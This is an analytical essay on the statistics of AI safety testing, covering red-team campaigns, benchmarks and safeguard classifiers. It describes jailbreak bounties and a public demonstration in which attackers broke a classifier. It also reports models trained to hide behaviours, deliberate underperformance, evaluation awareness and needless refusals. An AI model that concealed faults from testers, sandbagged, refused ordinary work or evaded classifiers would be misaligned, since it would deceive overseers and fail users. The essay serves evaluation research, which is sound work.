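The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for every purpose in the table at a rate of 1 in 100 but for none at 1 in 10,000. Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent trials, and concludes that below a rate of about 1 in 72,000, a clean result from any feasible set of fixed prompts would not even halve the odds that the system is dangerous.

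The harm rates are assumptions. Few developers have published measured rates for current models, and Kaur doesn't claim to know whether any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the limit. A developer can use the table to see what a test of a given size could establish about a harm of a given frequency, but not to find out how frequent the harm is.

Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more prompts than putting a bound on the harm rate of one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model's harm rate has fallen from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23 percent.

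The choice of row depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as costly as delaying an acceptable one. To minimise the expected cost, the regulator should allow release only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. If the odds were even before the test, the test has to cut them a hundredfold, which takes 9,204 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. In general, the likelihood ratio must be no higher than

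1 / (*L* × *O*),

where *L* is the cost of a wrongful release divided by the cost of a needless delay, and *O* is the odds of danger before the test. A regulator who began by thinking there was a 10 percent chance of danger would need only about 4,800 prompts. Two people can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about release, either because they weigh the costs differently or because one trusted the developer more to begin with.

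*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test for them.

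Sending a chatbot a prompt costs far less than driving a test car one mile, so a developer could easily send 300,000 prompts. Making them different enough to count as 300,000 separate tests is harder.

### Similar prompts and repeated replies

Test writers often produce prompts by filling in a template or rewording an earlier prompt. If a model has learned to refuse one version, it will probably refuse the others, so finding no failures on ten related prompts is weaker evidence of safety than finding none on ten unrelated prompts.

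Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives a rough number of independent ones. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153. The upper bound then rises from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent, or 200,000 harmful replies a day for the assistant. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

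Repeated replies to one prompt also form a family. In July 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts. But Anthropic had collected five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The four flagged prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful replies. The rate that matters to users is the rate per reply, which nobody can calculate from the published figures. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2*, described the model as "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal test. That could mean harmful replies fell from 8 percent to 4 percent, or from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

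As with the Llama 2 models, asking only once can miss many harmful replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B's most predictable reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent. They sampled about 3 million replies from this one model, far more than Kaur's limit of 100,000, but still covered only 313 requests.

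Small changes in wording can also affect the result. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful reply from the same model at about 1 in 8 million. The most successful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 28 percent. A tester who sent only the original request, even a million times, would probably have seen no harmful replies.

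Whether a test finds harmful replies can also depend on the sampling settings. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model's replies to one prompt. They found no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

### Searching for rare failures

Angell and colleagues describe a way to measure rare failures without waiting for them to occur, which developers can use if they have access to the model's weights. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 replies from the altered model, they could estimate harm rates of around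 1 in 10,000 for a single request. A rule-of-three bound that low would take 30,000 replies with no failures.

This makes Kaur's limit less discouraging but doesn't contradict it, because the limit applies to tests that count harmful replies occurring at their natural rate. The method has so far worked on small models answering a single message without step-by-step reasoning, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into its estimates.

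Nazeri and colleagues calculate a minimum harm rate for a prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in a reply gives the exact probability of that reply. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful replies that a search finds gives a lower bound on the prompt's harm rate, even if the search misses others. A developer might therefore see no harmful replies in a sample and still have proof that the harm rate is above zero, provided the judge is right that the replies found by the search are harmful.

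### Red-team campaigns and positive controls

Skilled attackers also search for failures instead of waiting for them, but their attempts must be counted differently. If an expert tries 100 wordings, choosing each in light of the last refusal, the attempts are not independent, because a mistaken idea of the model's weaknesses at the start could make all 100 fail. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial needs a different expert who starts again, knowing nothing of the first attempt. Kaur thinks developers are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each attempt separately.

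One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. It would fail against 10 percent of the dangerous models and 90 percent of the acceptable ones, so a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that at a dangerous rate of 1 in 1,000.

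Suppose the campaign would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, perhaps because the judge flags many harmless replies. Five separate campaigns that all fail would then provide only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than the single campaign in the first example. If the campaign would succeed equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence. An attack success rate measured only on dangerous models can't distinguish these cases. Kaur invented the percentages for illustration. The rate for acceptable models is especially hard to measure because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

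To measure how often a test catches dangerous models, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault. It is sensible to try the test on such a model before relying on it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build these models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models that could serve as positive controls. They trained each one to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then tried to find the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 percent with the best extra tool.

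Even if the investigating agent never flagged a sound model, finding nothing would lower a 50 percent suspicion that a model is unsound only to about 39 percent with chat alone, or 30 percent with the best tool. The experiment can't establish how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model, because it had to name ten suspected behaviours every time. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger current model might find more.

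A positive control is most useful if its fault resembles the one testers are worried about. With chat alone, the agent found a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. A developer who tested its procedure on the animal welfare behaviour would badly overestimate its chance of catching excessive deference. Evaluation awareness could cause a similar error if the model under test recognises the test and hides its fault better than the control did.

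### What developers disclose

Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had published about their models between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result included exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly results from similar prompts were correlated, so readers could not correct for clustering. The review is preliminary and leaves out the system cards of the past year and a half. Kaur, the paper's only author, works at the laboratory of APIsec, a security company. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the count of disclosures depends on one person's reading until somebody repeats the review.

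Kaur wants developers to publish the number of independent trials, the unit they counted, the upper bound and the success rate on a positive control. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which deals with content moderation records, suggests that evaluators also distinguish "no finding" from "uninformative", and set the boundary between them before extracting the data. It argues that the absence of a finding is never informative. That is reasonable for moderation records, where nobody knows how many users would have reported a problem, but too strong for a test with a known number of trials. For example, 3,000 independent prompts without a harmful reply are good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 on prompts of that kind.

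## Static benchmarks

Safety testers use static benchmarks to measure dangerous knowledge and harmful behaviour. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, tests dangerous knowledge with 279 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, including how to troubleshoot failed experiments. HarmBench tests behaviour with a set of harmful requests, and testers count how often a model complies. A model can know a great deal of virology and still refuse nearly every harmful request, so a developer may need both kinds of test.

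In its guidance on safety evaluations, Anthropic uses the term only for tests of behaviour. These tests measure whether a model's reply makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. The requests need not be malicious, since a bad answer about a drug's dose can hurt someone who asked with no harmful intent. By this definition, a virology exam isn't a safety evaluation, although developers have relied on such exams when deciding whether a model was safe to release.

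### What a score estimates

A benchmark score is the share of a benchmark's items on which a model's reply satisfied the benchmark's scoring rule. Changing the items or the rule changes what the score measures. For example, 172 of the 279 virology questions include images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves these out, so its virology score covers only the other 107 questions and isn't directly comparable with a score on all 279.

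The scoring rule can also have a large effect on benchmark scores. If a question lists five statements and exactly one is true, a random guess is right 1 time in 5. If any number of them may be true, including none, and only the exact set earns credit, a random guess is right 1 time in 32. A low score under the stricter rule may therefore be due to the rule as well as the difficulty of the questions.

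Applying a score to a deployed system takes further assumptions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, work through an example in which GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6 percent of HarmBench's copyright items. To estimate what such failures might cost a medium-sized platform, they multiply that rate by four other numbers:

- the share of requests that attempt this kind of attack (about 1 percent)
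- the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (about 0.2 percent)
- the number of requests a year (3.6 million)
- the average damages (about $31,600).

The result is roughly $10,000 a year. Only one of the five numbers comes from HarmBench, and some of the others are less reliable. For example, the 1 percent figure covers jailbreak attempts of every kind, because the researchers had no separate figure for copyright. They present the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a prediction, which seems right.

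### Ruling out a danger

For several years, developers could use low scores on knowledge tests to argue that a model was safe. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a Transformer article from around the start of 2025, describes the reasoning that a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation group METR, told the magazine that AI companies were implicitly relying on this argument.

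If a benchmark is easier than a dangerous task and requires some of the same knowledge, it is reasonable to argue that a system that fails the benchmark can't do the task. Someone who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. But most people who can swim a length couldn't swim the Channel either, so passing the benchmark is weak evidence that a system can do the task.

Failing a test for dangerous knowledge can be stronger evidence than passing it, and likelihood ratios measure how much stronger. Suppose 95 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones would pass a virology test. If a model was equally likely to be dangerous or harmless before the test, failing lowers the probability of danger from 50 percent to 11 percent, while passing raises it only to 61 percent. If nearly all models pass, dangerous or not, the test provides almost no evidence either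 way.

A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers got the model to do its best. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, that tests can confirm an ability but can't prove its absence. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5 to 71 percent with better supporting software, so ruling out an ability based on the lower score could have been badly wrong. A model might also underperform deliberately.

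The larger problem is that models began to do well on benchmarks they used to fail. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 percent on the LAB-Bench questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the score of about 79 percent that human experts achieved with internet access.

Models have since far outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the expert baseline as 22.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, scored 57.4 percent. Models that companies don't keep behind safeguards can also perform at expert level. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that an open model scored about the same as the experts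 and no better than other open models.

The rule-out argument depended on models knowing less than the people who can do the work. That is no longer true on this test, so the argument fails even though the score is only 57 percent.

None of this establishes that the models are dangerous. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so even a perfect score would be a score on a proxy. In one LAB-Bench test, a model must find errors planted in published protocols, but Batalis cautions that doing so is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. In an Anthropic trial with Mythos Preview, no participant produced a complete virology protocol, despite the model's score.

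Developers can write harder tests that are closer to the real task, and low scores on these would again be reassuring. Otherwise, as Chan told Transformer, the argument is no longer that the model can't do dangerous things, but that it can't do them under close watch. Tests of refusals and other safeguards then matter more, and many of the existing tests are crude.

### The review of 210 safety benchmarks

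Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in a paper first posted in January 2026. They found that 166 (79 percent) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of replies that pass or fail. Like most red-team results, these proportions don't show how severe the failures are. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing research, industry standards or usage policies.

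Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only for known risks, using predetermined triggers such as a fixed list of jailbreaks, and two look for unforeseen risks. Most (143) use single exchanges, although a person who wants something harmful may spread the request over a long conversation. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

Their ten recommendations fall into three groups. On coverage, they want benchmark authors to publish known blind spots, search for new failures, and treat ordinary machine learning problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety problems. On risk, they recommend that authors adjust failure rates for how common each kind of request is, justify severity scales, and report uncertainty. On measurement, they ask authors to define the harm in question, record the exact versions of models and judges, check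 prompts against real use, and revise the benchmark with help from the people it concerns.

The researchers tested their recommendations by building a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5 percent of the time. After accounting for use and severity, the researchers estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. The estimate depends on several assumptions about use, and the automated judge agreed exactly with an expert on only 77 percent of 30 sampled replies. Still, two models with the same failure rate can give inadequate replies to very different numbers of people.

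Criticism of pass-or-fail scoring is fair when someone uses the score to measure risk. It is less convincing when a developer only wants to know whether something has changed, since a crude rule that everyone applies the same way may be more useful than an unvalidated severity scale.

They also suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment. This can't be right in general, because a benchmark made up of deliberate attacks can have a failure rate thousands of times higher than the rate in ordinary traffic, as in the example of the public assistant.

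### Unrepresentative prompts

Benchmarks often give each category of harm similar weight, although users make some kinds of requests more often than others. To account for this, Yu and colleagues took the share of requests in each category that Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, did not refuse, and multiplied it by the category's share of requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The result is an estimate of how often users would get a reply they shouldn't.

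| Category | Not refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Expected replies per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. The paper gives figures equivalent to about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which don't match its formula and put the two categories in the wrong order.

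The model failed to refuse 10.4 percent of the time if all four categories count equally, and 15.4 percent if they are weighted by how common the requests are. The weighting corrects only the mix of categories. The weighted figure still depends on the assumptions that real requests within each category are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's, and that any reply other than a refusal is harmful. Neither assumption would hold for a user who asks for a summary of a violent novel.

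### Contamination and selection

Contamination means a model has had access to a benchmark's questions or answers, in its training data or during the test. On a test of dangerous knowledge, leaked answers make a model look more knowledgeable, and so more dangerous, than it is, while training on the prompts of a refusal test can make a model look safer than it is.

Testers can sometimes measure how much contamination affects a score. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected a score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. An improved check flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in ways the test didn't intend. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, the model still solved 8 of them, and its overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Contamination had barely changed the score, but Anthropic could find that out only by examining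 how the model had reached its answers. It is much harder to check whether a model is repeating something from its training data.

Keeping the questions secret helps. So does using new ones, though they don't stay new for long.

A developer can also weaken a test by using its results to guide training, even if the model never trains on the questions. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that Anthropic did this with Claude 4, running the same tests on many snapshots during training. nostalgebraist infers, though Anthropic didn't state this, that the company would continue until a snapshot passed enough of the tests and then release it, in which case the released model was bound to pass.

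Suppose an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If a developer tests ten snapshots with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 65 percent. Snapshots of one model are related, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a pass is still weaker evidence than a pass from a single attempt. A developer can avoid this problem by setting some tests aside and running them only once, on the model it has already chosen.

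### One try or every try

Many benchmarks give a model one try at each question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single try can miss. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times.

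The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on all four tries, so one mistake in 16 replies counts as failure. On that score the same five models averaged 85.8 percent.

If a model answers a prompt correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those replies, picked at random, are all correct is

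*C*(*c*, 4) / *C*(6, 4),

where *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The family's score is the product of this chance over its four prompts. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 replies to a family. Its single-try score is 96 percent. For the prompt with the mistake, the chance of four correct replies is 5/15, and for the other three it is 1, so the family's score is only 33 percent.

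The drop from about 97 to 86 percent is smaller than it would be if mistakes occurred at random, because mistakes cluster on particular prompts. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of being right on each try would get all 16 replies right only about 61 percent of the time. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall was consistent failure, on prompts that a model got wrong all six times. Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail close variants of it, so a tester with a limited budget may learn more by rewording a prompt than by repeating it.

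The same replies can produce very different scores, depending on how repeated tries are counted. GPT-6 Luna answered 75 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try, 85 percent at least once in four tries, and 61 percent on all four. To rule out dangerous knowledge, an evaluator should use the chance of at least one success, because a user can ask again. A test of reliable refusal should use the chance that the model refuses every time.

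*Humanity's First Exam* tests ability, not safety, and its scores don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of models had failed, so the exam is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be. But they guarded well against contamination. They keep 432 of the prompts private, and 16 of the 18 models came out after data collection ended.

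### Evaluation awareness

Developers now report signs of evaluation awareness in their system cards. *Overview*, from the same online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29 percent of the transcripts from a behavioural audit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation 96 percent of the time. The tests differed, so the figures don't establish how fast evaluation awareness is growing.

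Static benchmarks also don't establish how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. A model may suspect a test and act as it would have otherwise. It may also recognise a test without showing any sign that testers can detect, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

A model's awareness that it is being tested could raise or lower its score. If a model deliberately did badly in a virology test, a developer might wrongly rule out a danger. If it refused more often in a refusal test than in ordinary use, it would look safer than it is. But Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite pattern in OpenAI's models, so testers can't assume that awareness makes a model look safer. A better approach is to compare the model's behaviour on similar requests in a test and in realistic conditions, but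 a fixed list of prompts alone doesn't allow that comparison.

### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks take little human labor and are easy to repeat. In *Humanity's First Exam*, an automated judge graded 58,752 replies from 18 models. Gray Swan's public challenge needed almost 2,000 people, and nobody could repeat it exactly, because the competitors would know more the second time.

Repeating a fixed benchmark is especially useful for detecting regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. It is also well suited to showing that a new version scores better on particular tests, because a tester can compare the two versions prompt by prompt. Customers might reasonably take Anthropic's phrase "safer than its predecessor" to mean more than a better score on those tests.

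Testing two versions of a system on the same prompts can make a change in its failure rate easier to detect. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 prompts, the new version fails 130, and 95 of the failures are the same in both. The new version has then fixed 5 failures and introduced 35. If fixes and new failures were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen less than once in 500,000 comparisons. If the testers had instead used a different random set of prompts for each version, the difference between 100 and 130 failures would be only about twice what chance typically produces. The 1 in 500,000 figure assumes that the prompts are independent, and testers should rerun the prompts whose results changed in case the replies vary by chance. They can then read the 35 new failures to try to find out what went wrong.

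Changes that improve a model's refusal score can still make the model worse. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on HarmBench but be useless. For that reason, in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers to count needless refusals as failures alongside harmful replies. Claude Opus 5.5 needlessly refused 1.6 percent of the time in *Humanity's First Exam*, which had questions about things like colours, counting and the order of words.

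## Classifier accuracy reports

Like the model it protects, a safeguard classifier can let something dangerous through or block something harmless. The classifier is usually a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads users' requests, the model's replies or both. It scores how dangerous each one looks and flags any whose score passes a threshold the developer has chosen. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also stops more harmless ones, so neither error rate means much without the other.

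### Four measures from one table

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the imaginary assistant's 10 million daily requests is dangerous. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests and flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. The daily counts are roughly these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50,000 | 9,949,900 | 9,999,900 |

- The miss rate is 5 out of 100 dangerous requests, or 5 percent.
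- The false alarm rate is 50,000 out of 9,999,900 harmless requests, or 0.5 percent.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 95 out of 50,095, or about 0.2 percent.
- Overall accuracy is the share of all requests that it labels correctly, which is 99.5 percent.

Overall accuracy is the least useful of these measures. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.999 percent accurate, because its only errors would be the 100 dangerous requests it missed.

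Precision is low because of the base rate, which is how common dangerous requests are in the traffic. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate,

precision = (1 − *m*)*b* / [(1 − *m*)*b* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

In a test set where half the requests are dangerous, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.5 percent. A developer could accurately report that figure even if 499 of every 500 flags in live use were mistakes. For half the flags to be correct at the assistant's base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000.

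How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only asks the user to rephrase, 50,000 false alarms a day may be tolerable. If a person spends one minute on each flag, the developer needs about 100 full-time reviewers.

### Misses and repeated attempts

False alarms are fairly easy to measure, since nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless and a developer can count how much of it the classifier flags. Misses are much harder to find. The assistant's classifier misses 5 dangerous requests a day among 9.95 million unflagged ones, so a reviewer who read a random 100,000 of those would find 0.05 misses on average. A reviewer who found none could conclude only, using the rule of three, that there were probably fewer than 300 misses a day.

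Developers measure a classifier's miss rate on attacks they have written or collected, and the rate holds only for attacks of that kind. A classifier that misses 5 percent of blunt requests in English might miss far more in a language that was rare in its training data. People trying to evade it will also look for attacks that the test set left out.

Even if a reported miss rate of 5 percent is correct, the classifier offers limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If misses are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one request through (1 − 0.95^20). But if the classifier always gives the same text the same score, resubmitting a blocked request will fail every time, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can keep using it.

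Account bans limit how many times an attacker can try. If the developer closes an account at its third flag, the attacker's chance of getting something through before then is 14 percent. Using seven accounts would raise it back to 66 percent, so a ban works well only if new accounts are hard to get or easy to link to the old ones.

Bans also make false alarms more serious. If half a million honest users each send the assistant 20 harmless requests a day, about 70 of them will get three false alarms in a single day by chance. A chemistry student is more likely to be among them than a novelist. In a report on the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3, Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls and rapid response alongside its classifiers. Reviewers can use such measures to check an account's history before closing it.

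### The bounty on Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published three kinds of evidence about one safeguard, so they can be compared. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method that starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model writes many requests and replies for each category. The developers then translate and reword these, add imitations of known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the result. One classifier reads the request, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

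The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, so an occasional answer would be of little use.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. They had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated judge accepted an answer if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and cautiously state it as "over 3,000". Participants submitted 113 reports,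 of which nine answered more than six questions and none answered all ten.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a moment after the classifier had flagged it. They reasonably didn't count this against the classifier. But a member of the public would still have received the text, so it was a failure of the deployed system.

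The judge also made mistakes. Sharma and colleagues think many of the highest-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because long replies could earn points without containing much dangerous content. If so, the true results were better than the published ones.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal gaps. Whether partial success matters depends on the threat model. An attacker with a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps has a 0.6 percent chance of getting all ten. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to suggest that the classifiers could cut the help available to attackers by several orders of magnitude. But an attacker who already knows nine of the steps has a 60 percent chance of getting the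 one answer they need.

The bounty is also seriously limited as evidence about a product, because the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public website, and few customers would accept that.

### Test prompts and ordinary traffic

Sharma and colleagues then built a less strict version that covered only chemical weapons, and measured both of its error rates. Without the classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, blocked 14 percent of synthetic jailbreak prompts. With them, the system blocked more than 95 percent, and 4.4 percent of the jailbreaks succeeded. The paper describes 5,681 prompts that used techniques absent from the training data, but Anthropic's web article *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the number as 10,000.

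Either number makes the result look more precise than it is. If the 5,681 prompts were independent, the 95 percent interval around 4.4 percent would be 3.9 to 4.9 percent. But they all targeted the same ten questions, and some questions are much easier to get answered than others. In the bounty, the easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four. If results on the same question have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect makes the 5,681 prompts equivalent to about 190 independent ones, and the interval widens to 1.5 to 7.3 percent.

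The choice of attacks made a bigger difference. Prompts sampled from the bounty succeeded against the unguarded model about 14 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the synthetic prompts. Many participants had softened their questions to get past the filter, so the model's replies were often harmless. The two tests also used different scoring rules and versions of the model, but a reader's idea of how vulnerable Claude was would depend heavily on which result they saw.

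To measure how the classifiers affect ordinary users, Sharma and colleagues sampled 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic reported in its article that the increase was not statistically significant, which doesn't mean it was zero. If the researchers ran the same conversations with and without the classifiers, the classifiers probably caused nearly all of the 19 extra refusals, because adding a filter rarely makes a system refuse less. For the imaginary assistant, the same increase would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day.

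No single system both withstood thousands of hours of attack and added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The system that withstood the attacks refused 44 percent of traffic, and the one with the 0.38-point increase covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the bounty's full range of subjects, the false alarm rate was about 1.74 percent, but the bounty participants had never attacked that version.

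### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried. Anthropic analyzed the 339 who got past at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. This proved that a universal jailbreak of that system was possible. It did not contradict the 95 percent figure, because a filter can block nearly all of a fixed set of attacks and still fail against a new method.

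The demonstration also weakens the evidence from the bounty, in which no one broke the prototype. If 1 in 339 serious attackers could also have broken the prototype, there was still a 58 percent chance that none of the bounty's 183 active participants would. If attackers succeeded once every 3,700 hours on average, there was a 28 percent chance of no success in 4,720 hours. The prototype was probably harder to break than the system in the demonstration, given how much it refused, but the two results alone don't establish that.

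Anthropic points out that two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. They had an automated judge that showed whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real criminal could find out only by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to report a success.

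### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that evaluates each reply together with the request that produced it. The first stage, a detector that needs little compute, checks the model's internal activity in every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier.

Using two stages is a sensible way to handle low base rates. The first stage passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic. If it passed on the same share of the imaginary assistant's traffic, including 99 of the 100 dangerous requests, about 1 in 5,600 requests reaching the second stage would be dangerous, instead of 1 in 100,000. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time, but the user never notices it.

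Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying people to attack them. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single attack method could get the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This criterion partly addresses Willison's objection.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
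|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of weaknesses, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If it were as weak as the earlier design, testers would find about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The people testing each design also differed, as did the questions and prizes in some cases. The results favour the final system but are not conclusive.

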